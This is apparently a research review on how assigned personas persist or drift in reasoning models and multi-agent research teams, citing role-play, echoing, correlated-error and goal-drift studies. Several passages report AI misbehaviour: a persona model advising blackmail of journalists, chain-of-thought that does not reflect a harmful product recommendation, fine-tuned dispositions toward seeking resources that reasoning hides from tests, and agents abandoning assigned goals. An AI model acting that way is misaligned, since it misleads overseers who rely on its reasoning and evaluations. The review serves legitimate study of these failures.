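Feng, Dou and Kong (2025), in *Reasoning Does Not Necessarily Improve Role-Playing Ability*, tested 24 models on six role-play benchmarks. For 17 of the models, they compared direct answers with answers that followed step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning tended to lower scores on four benchmarks and raise them on two. One of the four has questions about why a character made a particular choice, so reasoning harmed more than the character's voice. Models trained to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1, also generally did poorly.

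To find out why, the researchers examined cases in which reasoning had made a small Qwen model's answers worse. They identified two causes, which Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) then tried to fix in *Thinking in Character*. In attention diversion, the model focuses on the problem and neglects its role. In style drift, the reasoning turns formal and structured when the character's thoughts would be vivid or emotional. Style drift may hardly matter when the character is a scientist, since scientists often do think formally. Attention diversion is the greater danger for an autonomous researcher because it is always working on a problem.

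Tang and colleagues train Llama 3 8B in two stages. They first have a reasoning model write thoughts from a template that begins "I am" and covers the character's feelings, experience and goals, and they train Llama to imitate these thoughts. They then train it on pairs of reasoning traces to prefer the one whose style suits the scene. The table compares this method with several alternatives on two benchmarks, where higher scores are better.

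| Version of Llama 3 8B | CharacterBench | SocialBench |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play without reasoning | 3.19 | 57.2 |
| Trained on generic reasoning | 3.57 | 61.1 |
| Same model, reasoning suppressed | 3.49 | 59.2 |
| Same model, forced to reason for longer | 3.05 | 61.5 |
| Trained on role-aware reasoning | 3.69 | 65.4 |

Role-aware reasoning scored highest on both, but the gain over generic reasoning on CharacterBench was small. Suppressing the generic model's reasoning lowered its score there by only 0.08 points, so most of its advantage over the first model came from training rather than from reasoning before it answered. Forcing it to reason for longer did much more harm, lowering its score for remembering earlier parts of the conversation from 3.81 to 2.59, although it got better at staying within what the character could know.

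The method changed the reasoning less than its name suggests. GPT-4o's average rating of how closely the traces kept to the character rose from 3.54 to 3.83 out of 5. When playing a greedy, arrogant bun shop owner, the generic model planned his reply from outside the character, with notes such as "I need to stay consistent with that". The role-aware model used the first person, writing "I am the Baozi Shop Owner, so I should probably consider my traits". This still reads like an assistant writing for him, because a real shop owner doesn't consult a list of his traits.

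The second stage could also weaken a simulated scientist's persona. For analytical scenes, it rewards reasoning that focuses on facts rather than on the character's knowledge, though the prompt still asks for thoughts that fit the character. That may suit a shop owner doing his accounts, but a scientist's character lies largely in how she analyses facts. Training that separates the two could remove the traits the laboratory wanted to keep.

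### Rewarding role-aware reasoning

*Character-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, used reinforcement learning. The model had to state in its reasoning which of ten aspects of the character, such as worldview or emotion, mattered at that moment, and then describe that aspect. It earned rewards for picking the same aspect as a reference answer and for using similar words. This training raised Qwen2.5 7B's CharacterBench average from 3.726 to 3.832. The 2025 method reached only 3.737 on the same model, so its larger gain on Llama may partly reflect a weak starting point.

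*Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that such rewards can favour generic responses. Its model interprets the situation, works out the character's emotional reaction, and then chooses what the character would try to achieve. This structure alone improved Llama 3.3 70B's average on CoSER, another role-play benchmark, by 5.2%. But when the researchers added reinforcement learning, models kept producing stock phrases that would suit almost any character, even as their rewards rose.

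Their remedy gives more weight to words that depend on the character. At each token, they compare the model's uncertainty with and without the character's profile:

s(*t*) = H(p⁻) − H(p⁺), with H(p) = −Σ p(*v*) log p(*v*),

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the next-token probabilities with and without the profile, and *v* runs over the possible tokens. If s(*t*) is far from zero, the profile is affecting what the model writes, and training reinforces that token more strongly when the whole reply scores well.

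With this method, Qwen2.5 7B's CoSER average rose from 41.31 to 47.74, but its score for character fidelity barely moved, from 37.42 to 37.50. Standard reinforcement learning raised the average to 45.82 and lowered fidelity to 34.45. The replies improved on other criteria, such as how human they seemed, so an overall role-play score can hide flat or falling fidelity. The method did raise fidelity by about four points for two other small models.

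A laboratory could adapt this comparison to check whether a persona description affects the chain of thought, but it would need a measure such as KL divergence instead of entropy. Suppose that without the description, the model would accept a reading with probability 0.9 and repeat the measurement with probability 0.1, and that the description reverses these probabilities. The entropy is the same in both cases, so s(*t*) is 0 even though the description has reversed the decision. The KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities is 0.9 ln 9 + 0.1 ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76, which would reveal the change.

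### Several "personas" in one trace

Researchers can also track a model's activations while it reasons. Herrmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* using eight directions, which they built by the usual method of contrasting prompts. They call these directions personas, though each represents a stage of problem-solving, such as planning or verifying, rather than a person. They measured how far the activations lay along each direction at every token, and they call the resulting set of curves a polylogue.

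On average, the "interpreter" direction was strongest at the start of a trace, when the model restates the question, and the "arbiter" direction was strongest at the end, when it commits to an answer. For individual paragraphs, the match between text and activations was weak. The researchers had another model label each paragraph with one of the eight stages, then checked how high that label came when they ranked the stages by activation. In two of the four models, this ranking did no better than a fixed ranking of the stages from most to least common.

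The curves predicted whether the final answer would be correct, but not clearly better than curves built from random directions. The eight directions also overlapped so much that they amounted to fewer than four independent ones. A study that tracks a direction for the materials scientist through a chain of thought therefore needs to run the same analysis with random directions. Otherwise, a curve that seems to show the persona fading might show only that the model has moved from planning to calculating.

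### The same identity, different behaviour

A model can hold firmly to a character's name without adopting much else about the character. *Personascope*, a test suite that Berczi, Kim and colleagues released in June 2026, measures identity and values separately, using a judge model to score 30 items. Persona-adoption depth combines the items on identity, such as whether the model still claims to be the character when told to step out of any role. Value drift measures how far the persona changes the model's behaviour on questions that involve values.

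The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the persona of Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in four ways: biographical examples in the context, a short system prompt, and two kinds of fine-tuning. All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort in nearly the same way. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in its context broke character and refused. The other three gave advice, ranging from restrictive media laws to blackmail.

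No version behaved very differently without also claiming the identity. If that holds more widely, a model that no longer claims to be the scientist probably isn't acting much like her either, but one that still claims to be her may or may not be. The samples were small, though, usually eight answers per question, and the wording of the question strongly affected the answers. One model fine-tuned as Voldemort described itself as a subordinate aide 80% of the time when the question suggested this, and never when the question was open.

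The value-drift score also wouldn't work for a scientist as it stands. Five of its six components measure refusals of harmful requests and alignment with human values, so it detects only drift towards harm. A simulated Marie Curie scored close to zero even when the model adopted her identity deeply, because she has no harmful values for it to adopt. The score therefore doesn't show whether the model would have made Curie's decisions in the laboratory. Testing that would require questions on which she and other careful scientists would disagree.

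### What a simulated Darwin believes

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested whether a model that plays a historical figure also treats that figure's beliefs as true. The main test used claims the figure would have accepted but that are now known to be false. Charles Darwin, for example, would have agreed that light travels through an invisible substance called the luminiferous aether.

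Researchers trained a truth probe, which finds a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones, and scaled it so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character answers for each of 15 personas, ten of them historical figures and five typical people of particular periods. The fine-tuned models claimed the right identity 98% of the time, but the probe's score for the personas' outdated beliefs rose by only 0.05.

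The models' behaviour fitted this result. When the researchers had each model assert an outdated belief and then replied that many experts disagreed, the models stood by the belief only 14% of the time. In an exchange that Sturgeon and colleagues published, the simulated Darwin still speaks in character as he withdraws the claim about the aether, saying "I confess I am no physicist".

The real Darwin might also have conceded, since optics wasn't his field. But general modesty can't explain the whole result, because the models defended 65% of the claims accepted both in the persona's time and today. The persona had some effect, since the models defended only 0.5% of the false claims that the historical figure would have rejected.

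In the test closest to research, the fine-tuned models answered a further question whose answer depended on the persona's belief. They reasoned from that belief 34.5% of the time. Open Character Training, a more thorough method, also trains a model on a written account of the character's outlook and on the character's reflections about itself. It raised this figure to 70% and the rate of defending beliefs to 62%, and moved the beliefs 0.12 towards "true". How deeply a persona affects a model therefore depends partly on the training method.

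Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track how plausible a claim sounds instead of what the model believes. A living scientist also shares most of her factual beliefs with the model, so her beliefs would conflict with the model's less often than Darwin's do, and the conflicts would arise where she is most distinctive. If she distrusts an instrument that most papers treat as reliable, a lightly trained simulation might voice her distrust when asked, then plan the next experiment as if the instrument were reliable.

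### Reasoning that hides a change

In Darwin's case, the persona changed what the model said more than what it represented as true. A real change in the model can also fail to show in its answers. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, produced such a change by fine-tuning Qwen3.5 9B on 6,000 medical answers, some correct and some subtly harmful. The test questions were unrelated to medicine and checked whether the model would turn down resources or influence that its task didn't require.

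With reasoning switched off, the model trained on three-quarters harmful answers turned down these chances 30.4 percentage points less often than a version trained only on correct answers. With reasoning on, the difference was 1.2 points, too small to distinguish from noise. The change appeared with reasoning on only when at least 90% of the training answers were harmful.

In a separate run, just 256 tokens of reasoning cut the difference from 20.9 points to 4.7, even though the software usually stopped the model before it had finished thinking. Filling the same space with repeated dots also seemed to hide some of the change, though Kaplan considers that result uncertain. A classifier rated 94.8% of the reasoning and 95.1% of the answers as aligned, so the model wasn't hiding misaligned reasoning behind aligned answers.

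Kaplan suggests that the fine-tuning, which used answers without reasoning, mainly changed how the model behaves when it answers directly. Reasoning may also bring back behavior from the model's original training. If so, reasoning before each decision could similarly pull a model simulating a scientist back towards the default assistant. This is speculative, because Kaplan's model had no assigned persona and the change came from fine-tuning, not from a long run.

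One part of the study comes closer to a long run. Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the original model's context, written as though the model had given the answers itself. With reasoning on, its answers to the test questions hardly changed. The older models, by contrast, copied their own earlier lapses in long conversations, so reasoning may protect against such copying. But Kaplan didn't repeat the test with reasoning off, and the examples also caused the model to run out of tokens before answering 55 of 790 questions.

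A persona test applies only to the reasoning setting it used. If a laboratory interviews its simulated scientist with full reasoning but limits reasoning during the run to save money, the interview may describe a different individual from the one doing the work.

### Does the reasoning have to be in character?

One could reply that it makes little difference whether the chain of thought reads "I don't trust this" or "she wouldn't trust this", as long as the conclusions match and the simulation asks for a second instrument whenever the real scientist would. An assistant that carefully works out what she would do might even be more accurate than one that improvises in her voice. *HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a method for training role-play models, uses both the character's first-person thoughts and the model's third-person reasoning about the role, and keeps them separate.

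The written reasoning may not determine the model's decision. In *Faithful to the Persona, Unfaithful to the Decision*, Petrova and Burden studied models that recommended harmful products after a prompt told them to maximise profit. The chain of thought appeared to weigh safety against profit, but a persona direction in the activations accounted for most of the decision. The text still had some influence, since swapping its content changed the outcome about two-thirds as much as swapping the system prompt. So whether the model reasons in the first or third person doesn't prove whether it is applying the scientist's standards.

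The reply is right about style, but it is weaker as a reason to ignore the reasoning. A laboratory can check the model's conclusions only where it knows what the real scientist would conclude, and it would use an emulated researcher mainly on questions she hasn't answered. On those questions, confidence in the model depends on whether it reaches its conclusions in a way that would also work on new problems. An assistant that asks for a second instrument because the persona description mentions one may not respond as she would when the two instruments disagree.

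A model that reasons about the persona in the third person also has to keep considering her character. The bun-shop trace referred to the owner's character throughout because the only task was to produce his next line. In a research run, the task is to explain why the batteries fail, and a model could do that without considering the persona at all. Attention diversion would then produce a chain of thought that is sensible and well written but entirely the assistant's.

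Developers can influence the point of view of the model's reasoning directly. SourcePulse's *deepseek_v4_rolepaly_instruct* describes an instruction that tells DeepSeek V4 to think either in a first-person inner monologue or in "pure analysis". SourceForge notes that it doesn't always work. The instruction goes at the end of the first user message, and some scaffolds discard that message during compaction. In a long run, the model might therefore stop thinking as the character even if a system prompt keeps it talking as one.

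### Reasoning and answers over a long run

No published study appears to have tracked a persona separately in a model's reasoning and in its answers over a long run. Kaplan scored the two separately, but on single questions after fine-tuning. Herrmann and colleagues followed activations through one chain of thought at a time, and Lu and colleagues turned off Qwen's reasoning when they tracked personas across conversations. It is therefore unknown whether a persona disappears from the reasoning first. This order seems likely, since a model can easily apply a description of how someone talks when it writes its answer.

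A laboratory could test this by copying the run at real decisions throughout it, letting one copy reason as usual and making another decide without reasoning. It would then repeat both with the persona description removed. If removing the description changed what the model wrote but not which experiment it chose, the persona would no longer be affecting the simulated person's decisions, even if the writing still sounded like her.

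Judging the reasoning itself would require a record of how the real scientist thinks. Novels contain such a record for fictional characters, and in *Guess What I am Thinking*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the characters' inner monologues with thoughts generated by models. A scientist's published papers are a poor substitute because they leave out most of the doubts and abandoned ideas that led to the result. Her notebooks would be better, as would recordings of her thinking aloud while she decides whether to believe an instrument reading.

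## Teams of agents with assigned roles

Many AI research systems divide a project among agents with different roles, and each agent reads a lot of what the others write. The laboratory in *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) has proposers, a principal investigator, a computational researcher, an experimentalist, a manager and reviewers. They can reject one another's work or ask for revisions. A role may be only a few lines of prompt. *VERITAS* (2026), a system for testing hypotheses with medical images, gives each agent a title, an area of expertise, a goal and a job description.

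A critic is useful because it may catch a problem the theorist has missed. If it comes to reason like the theorist, its approval adds little, although the project log will still show that two agents approved the result. The benefit of a team therefore depends on its roles staying different throughout the run. Different personas may not help much even at the start. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (2025) cites two studies in which mixed teams, such as stubborn and suggestible agents, did better than uniform ones, but it found that persona and temperature affected consensus while improving accuracy very little.

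### When the customer becomes the seller

In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied conversations between two agents with opposed roles, with no human taking part. One agent played a customer and the other a seller, in hotel booking, car sales or supply-chain purchasing. Each had private instructions, tools and a scoring rule, and saw only the other's messages. The researchers paired 22 versions of the customer, using models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, with three versions of the seller. They ran over 2,500 conversations, including a later test on medical consultations. GPT-4o judged whether either agent had abandoned its role for its partner's, and agreed with human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150.

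In one conversation, the customer wanted lithium-ion cells and the seller couldn't find them in its catalogue. The customer, played by OpenAI's reasoning model o3, replied, "Great news—we can meet your requirements", and offered to supply 100,000 cells at $3.20 each.

The rate of echoing varied widely between models. GPT-5 customers echoed the seller in 2–10% of conversations, depending on the domain, and Gemini 2.5 Flash customers in 64–73%. GPT-4o's rate was 17% in supply-chain purchasing but 58% in car sales. Larger models didn't necessarily echo less, since the small Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 11.5%. All these models are now more than a year old. The rates also depend on which model judges the conversations. On one sample, GPT-4o detected echoing in 28% and GPT-4.1 in 46%.

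Models that reasoned before replying echoed only slightly less often than those that didn't (32.8% of conversations versus 37.7%), and their rate was almost identical at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Telling the customer that it wasn't responsible for the hotel's success didn't eliminate echoing either. The agents closed a deal in 93% of all conversations, and the researchers looked for echoing only in those, so checking whether the agents had finished the task would have missed every failure they counted.

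Echoing began at turn 7.6 on average, in conversations that often ended before turn ten. Shekkizhar and colleagues suspect that attention to the role decays as the conversation grows. But the agents also tend to close the deal at about this point, and in some published examples the customer confirms the booking in the hotel's words, such as "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" Echoing may therefore depend more on the stage of the conversation than on its length.

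### Why an agent takes the wrong role

Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude from the models' reasoning traces that an agent often infers its role from the conversation instead of its instructions. In one trace, a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent playing the customer treats its own booking requirements as a user's request, as an assistant would, and plans to report back to that user "to keep things flowing". It then talks like hotel staff. In the traces, agents rarely check whether a customer would say what they are about to say.

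Other traces fit this explanation less well. After one booking, a customer's trace reads, "I've got that offer safely tucked away", which Shekkizhar and colleagues take as a sign that the model thought confirming the booking was its job. But the customers had a tool for saving offers, so the model may still have been acting as a customer. In the trace printed for the o3 customer, the model writes "As a customer agent" and plans an inquiry to suppliers, but the message it then writes is a supplier's proposal. The researchers also acknowledge that many traces looked like justifications for decisions the model had already made.

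Customers took on the seller's role far more often than sellers took on the customer's. If agents were just copying their partners, both should have done it about equally. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to serve customers but rarely to play them. A customer agent that starts to sound like a hotel clerk may therefore be reverting to its default assistant role, which resembles the clerk's. But a patient is no more like an assistant than a hotel guest is, and echoing was much rarer in medical consultations, at 2% for GPT-5 and 15–18% for the Gemini 2.5 models. The researchers think the doctor's clear authority may have kept the roles distinct.

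If personas drift partly because the model reverts to its usual assistant behavior, an agent playing a critic is probably more likely to drift than one playing a colleague who helps finish the work, because refusing to approve something is further from that behavior.

Luo and Laban tested a simpler cause, the labels that software puts on the conversation. A chat model usually receives a history in which each message is labelled "user" or "assistant", and it writes the next assistant message. If two agents share one labelled transcript, the labels can be wrong for one of them, which then receives its partner's words labelled as its own. Luo and Laban compared this arrangement with one that relabels the history for each agent, so that its own messages are always labelled "assistant". Human annotators found echoing in 9–82% of conversations with shared labels, depending on the pair of models,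 and in none with relabelling.

The true rate after relabelling may not be zero. A model judge flagged 3–24% of the relabelled conversations. The annotators overruled every flag, although 97% of the judge's flags on a sample with shared labels had been correct. Wrong labels also can't be the only cause of echoing. Code published by Shekkizhar and colleagues labels the customer's own messages as the assistant's, so their customers apparently had correct labels and still changed roles.

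Relabelling did much less to preserve the rest of the persona. It lowered Luo and Laban's drift score, which runs from 0 to 2, by at most 0.042 across questions about values, motivation and coping with stress. A critic on a research team might therefore never mistake itself for the theorist but still gradually lose its critical standards.

Luo and Laban also suggest that the two agents reinforce each other's mistakes. In one car sale from *Echoing*, the customer offered, as a seller would, to "include the backup camera for you", and the salesman called it a great deal and started the paperwork. A human would probably have objected. Without an objection, the mistake stays in both agents' histories as an example to copy. Li and colleagues' first chatbot-to-chatbot experiment had already shown that a model can pick up its partner's persona.

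Shekkizhar and colleagues tried reminding agents of their roles by adding text to the agents' own earlier messages, but the agents began including the reminder in what they said. Making each agent state its role in a separate field before every message worked better, reducing echoing to about 9% in GPT and Claude models. They didn't test this on Gemini models, one of which had performed worst. An agent could also label every message "critic" and still approve everything it reads.

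### Do research teams converge?

Members of a research team share a goal, so they have more reason to agree than customers and sellers, whose interests are opposed. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which separate agents propose hypotheses, review them, rank them through simulated debates and refine the best ones. In the study, all the agents ran on Gemini 2.0 models, with different prompts for different jobs.

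One agent summarises the recurring criticisms, and the software adds its summary to every other agent's prompt. This improved the reviews' score for separating correct hypotheses from incorrect ones, on questions drawn from recent papers, from 0.521 to 0.597, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But giving every agent the same text could make them more alike. Gottweis and colleagues measured what the agents contributed, which doesn't show whether their roles stayed distinct.

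Their results suggest that an agent needs more than a description of its role. The reviewing agent gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. Without search, the agent lacked the information to recognize that the ideas were unoriginal, even though it had been instructed to act as a peer reviewer.

Another system, Station, described in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), changes the model along with the role. Each experienced agent must regularly stop and review its work as "an external human researcher". The review takes three turns, during which the software switches the agent to GPT-5.5 because the developers found GPT models more rigorous and neutral. This might give the materials scientist a fresh opinion, but if the review stayed in her history, it would include three turns written as somebody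 else.

Few published studies seem to measure whether roles converge in research teams. The nearest evidence comes from *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, in which Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had teams of DeepSeek-V3 agents discuss AI research and write proposals. They ran 50 discussions on each of 20 topics for each kind of team, then estimated how many distinct ideas the proposals contained. Teams of early-career researchers scored 8.08, while teams of experts from different fields scored 4.65. A model judge rated the experts' proposals somewhat better, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88.

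So different areas of expertise didn't produce more varied ideas. Adding agents didn't help much either. As teams grew from three members to seven, distinct ideas per member fell from 1.03 to 0.47, so the total rose only from about 3.1 to 3.3.

These figures compare the final proposals of separate teams, so they don't show that the members of any one team became alike. A team of experts could reach the same compromise 50 times even if its members argued from different positions in every discussion. Chen and colleagues found that, over the rounds of a discussion, the group settled on a general direction while its ideas became more varied around it.

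Having agents write down ideas before talking produced the most variety early in the discussion. But keeping agents apart for the whole project can hurt performance. When *AutoScientists* (2026) removed both feedback between agents and their shared records, the score on one biology task fell from 0.924 to 0.435. A laboratory would probably do better to collect independent judgments first and let its agents argue afterwards.

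### Agreement without loss of role

Agents can come to agree without losing their roles. The materials scientist should accept the low reading from cell 14 if a theorist shows her that a second instrument has confirmed it. If she accepts it only because three colleagues have repeated it, she has conformed. If she then also stops asking for confirmation of the next reading, she has lost part of her role.

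Similar opinions at the end of a discussion don't necessarily mean that agents have lost their roles. In the debates of *The Social Laboratory* (2025), the similarity of the agents' final positions averaged 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven, yet their personas gave them stable psychological profiles. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) found that agents without assigned roles also grew more alike in wording and ideas as they talked. A study of role loss therefore needs a control team without roles.

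In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave agents national personas, put them in groups of five, and asked each for its opinion in private before and after the discussion. This method can distinguish an agent that only goes along with the group in public from one whose opinion has changed. Some agents even took on a different persona just because it had been mentioned, a change that no argument could justify.

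Pressure to agree can also come from the prompt. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), 55–65% of agents with a private objection conformed in groups of 10 to 40. But the prompt told them to share their thoughts "while fitting in", so they were partly following instructions. According to a summary in *CONCAT* (2026), repeating a wrong answer can lead a model to abandon a correct one, though larger models and initially confident ones resist better.

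Discussion is valuable when agents exchange reasons that others can check. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that an agent with a correct step can present an argument its peers can verify. Agents have less opportunity to do this when they agree quickly, and *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving* (2024) found that most discussions between older models reached consensus within three turns.

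### How much five opinions are worth

Suppose a laboratory asks *n* agents to estimate a cell's capacity and averages their answers. Each agent's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two agents have correlation *r*. The variance of the average is

Var = (1/*n*²) × [*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*σ²] = (σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

The average of *m* independent agents would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

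*n*_eff = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

If five agents' errors correlate at *r* = 0.6, the agents carry as much information as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6) ≈ 1.5 independent agents. Adding agents hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/*r*, which is about 1.7 here. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the variance formula behind this calculation for the share of agents that vote correctly.

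A correlation of 0.6 is realistic for a single model. *Multi-agent Scaling* measured correlations of 0.53 to 0.97 among repeated answers from the same model. At those levels, five answers would be equivalent to between 1.0 and 1.6 independent ones. Part of this correlation exists because some questions are harder than others.

Using different models doesn't guarantee independent judgments. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to 2.18 independent judges, and all nine were wrong on the same 5.1% of items. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), the stock-market predictions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had a correlation of 0.96, making the three equivalent to 1.03 independent models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer, so choosing different developers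 should help somewhat, but it also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

Drift could matter for a panel of five emulated researchers built on one model even if each of them changed only a little. Suppose their personas initially keep the correlation between their errors down to 0.3, so that the panel is equivalent to about 2.3 independent researchers. If all five drift towards the default assistant and the correlation rises to 0.9, the panel is equivalent to only 1.1, although the laboratory would still get five approvals in five different voices. Real researchers also share errors, since they read the same papers and learn the same methods, so the panel's correlation should be compared with the correlation among the five people being emulated.

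The formula applies to averages and votes, but a panel can also help when just one member finds a flaw and proves it to the others. If five researchers each had an independent 50% chance of finding the flaw, at least one would find it 97% of the time, compared with 50% if they always noticed the same things.

A laboratory could check for this convergence with forked probes. Early and late in the run, it would privately give each member problems with known answers and calculate how strongly the members' errors correlated. It would then give the same problems to copies of the agents without personas. If the members' errors had become as strongly correlated as those of the copies, the personas would no longer be making the panel's judgments more independent.

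## Telling drift from a change of mind

An emulation of a researcher that never changed its mind would be unfaithful, because a good researcher would not keep her opinion through months of contrary results. Suppose the materials scientist starts her project doubting that the electrolyte is making the cells fail, and ends it fairly sure that it is. A laboratory that compared her answers at step 1 and step 3,000 might conclude that her persona had drifted, when she may only have been persuaded by her results.

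Her standards can also change for good reasons. If the second instrument has agreed with the first 40 times out of 40, the two probably disagree less than about 7% of the time (0.93^40 ≈ 0.05), and she might reasonably stop checking routine readings. The log would look the same if she stopped because the model had slipped into the default assistant's habits.

The laboratory therefore has to find out what caused a change. In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) similarly distinguish chatbot users who revise a view because of new evidence from those who drift because the chatbot keeps nudging them. Their annotators work from a log of the new facts in each session, and a laboratory could keep a similar log of a research run. Natangelo adds that a system should state any change of position explicitly, with its rationale and any new evidence.

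A stated rationale isn't enough to show a change of mind, though. Philosophers distinguish having a good reason for a belief from holding the belief because of that reason. A juror might hear conclusive evidence but convict because of the defendant's accent. A model can likewise write a sound argument for a view that something else in its context produced. To find the cause, the laboratory has to vary the evidence or the context and see whether the view changes.

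### Removing the evidence

Geng and colleagues tested assistants that had no assigned persona. The assistants answered questions on issues such as gun control before and after they read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched a subject on the web. Grok 4's stated positions shifted by 27.2% after reading, and GPT-5's by 13.5%. After web research, GPT-5's stated positions shifted by only 1.7%, but its choices of action shifted by 9.9%.

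The researchers then blanked out the sentences most relevant to each question. In a small test with three conservative texts, Grok 4's positions shifted by 90% both with the full text and without the 200 most relevant sentences. Geng and colleagues conclude that the overall framing matters more than specific information. But the 50 most relevant sentences alone also produced a 90% shift, so the specific information may have been enough by itself. A long book also makes the same case in many places, so blanking out some sentences may not remove it. Similarly, a research conclusion can rest on overlapping results, so even a well-founded conclusion may not change when one result is removed.

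Another test doesn't require anyone to decide which evidence is relevant. A rational person can't expect her confidence to rise, because if she expected to be more confident tomorrow, she should be more confident now. In symbols,

E[*p*_later | *p*_now] = *p*_now.

*Martingale Score* (2025) checks this by fitting a line to many changes of belief:

*p*_later − *p*_now = α + β × *p*_now.

If β is positive, high confidence tends to rise and low confidence to fall, which suggests entrenchment. A steady pull towards the default assistant's views would tend to make β negative. But this test needs many claims and can't classify a single change. It also assumes that the starting beliefs were well calibrated. An overly sceptical scientist's confidence in true claims would rise predictably, and rightly, as evidence came in.

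### Irrelevant text and copied behaviour

The laboratory could also give a copy of the scientist an equal amount of irrelevant text. If the copy's view changes just as much, the evidence probably didn't cause the change. Register drift fails this test, since unrelated coding sessions produce about as much of it. But passing the test doesn't show that a change was reasonable, because persuasion and imitation can also affect a model in ways that irrelevant text doesn't.

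Studies of goal drift, in which an agent stops pursuing its assigned goal, show the difference. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt told each agent to maximise profits or minimise emissions, while emails and news articles argued for the other goal. The drift score was

GD = φ_baseline − φ_test,

where φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal. If that share was 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the score was 0.2. The researchers counted negative scores as zero.

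In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the other goal temporarily and then switch back. Most models drifted more when this phase was longer. Replacing the phase with a single token repeated to the same length reduced drift substantially in almost every case. When the researchers replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. Arike and colleagues call this only suggestive evidence that the agents were copying their own past behaviour. But an agent that copied the random strings also couldn't use its tools, which would have given it a high drift score whatever its goal.

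Newer models resist the pressure better but can still inherit drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found that every model they tested except the old GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal for 30 steps. They then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal. The models recovered much better in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends on the task.

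Drift was easy to identify in these studies because the system prompt fixed the goal and the agents read nothing that permitted them to change it. It is harder to identify when an agent encounters a real reason to disobey. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to favour, for example, speed over security, and put comments in the code supporting the opposite priority. By the ninth of 12 tasks, GPT-5 mini was breaking the speed instruction in every run. It rarely broke the opposite instruction, to put security first.

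Saebo and colleagues count every violation as drift. But in their privacy experiment, one comment warned that auditors had found raw personal data in the output and that the company could face major fines. A conscientious engineer would at least have stopped to ask. The materials scientist might also depart from her instructions for a good reason, and a score that only counts departures would mark this as a failure.

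### Reordering the evidence

Under Bayes' rule, the order of the evidence doesn't matter. When two results are independent given the truth of the claim,

final odds = initial odds × LR₁ × LR₂,

where each likelihood ratio LR is how many times likelier the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. If shuffling the results changes the scientist's conclusion, something besides their content is affecting it.

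Language models often fail this test. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), a Gaussian process, a standard statistical model, reached the same final state whatever the order of the observations, while a language model could reach different ones. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a formula for such effects. In terms of log-odds L, the belief after two messages is

L₂ = (1 + *a*)² L₀ + (1 + *a*) *w*₁ + *w*₂,

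where L₀ is the starting belief, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights of the messages, and *a* is how much the model over- or underweights what it already believes. Order doesn't matter if *a* = 0. Suppose *a* = −0.2, the model starts at 50%, and it reads one result with weight +2 and another with weight −2. It ends at 40% if the supporting result comes first and at 60% if it comes last.

Reasoning before answering may not change this much. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same piece of evidence at four positions among neutral text. When Qwen3 wrote out its reasoning, its confidence with the evidence first fell by 0.49 decibans relative to its confidence with the evidence later. At 50% confidence, that is less than three percentage points.

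Order effects don't prove drift, however, because people show them too. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) cites work by Hogarth and Einhorn in which people gave too much weight to either the earliest or the latest evidence. A faithful emulation would reproduce the real scientist's order effects. Shuffling a project's results also doesn't always make sense, since the scientist may have run one experiment only because of what another showed. A better sign of drift would be sensitivity to order that grew during the run.

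### Moving towards the default view

If a simulated person keeps adopting the default assistant's opinions, drift is a likely explanation. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (2024) found that simulated Republicans and Democrats generally conformed to the underlying model's biases, even when these conflicted with their assigned identities.

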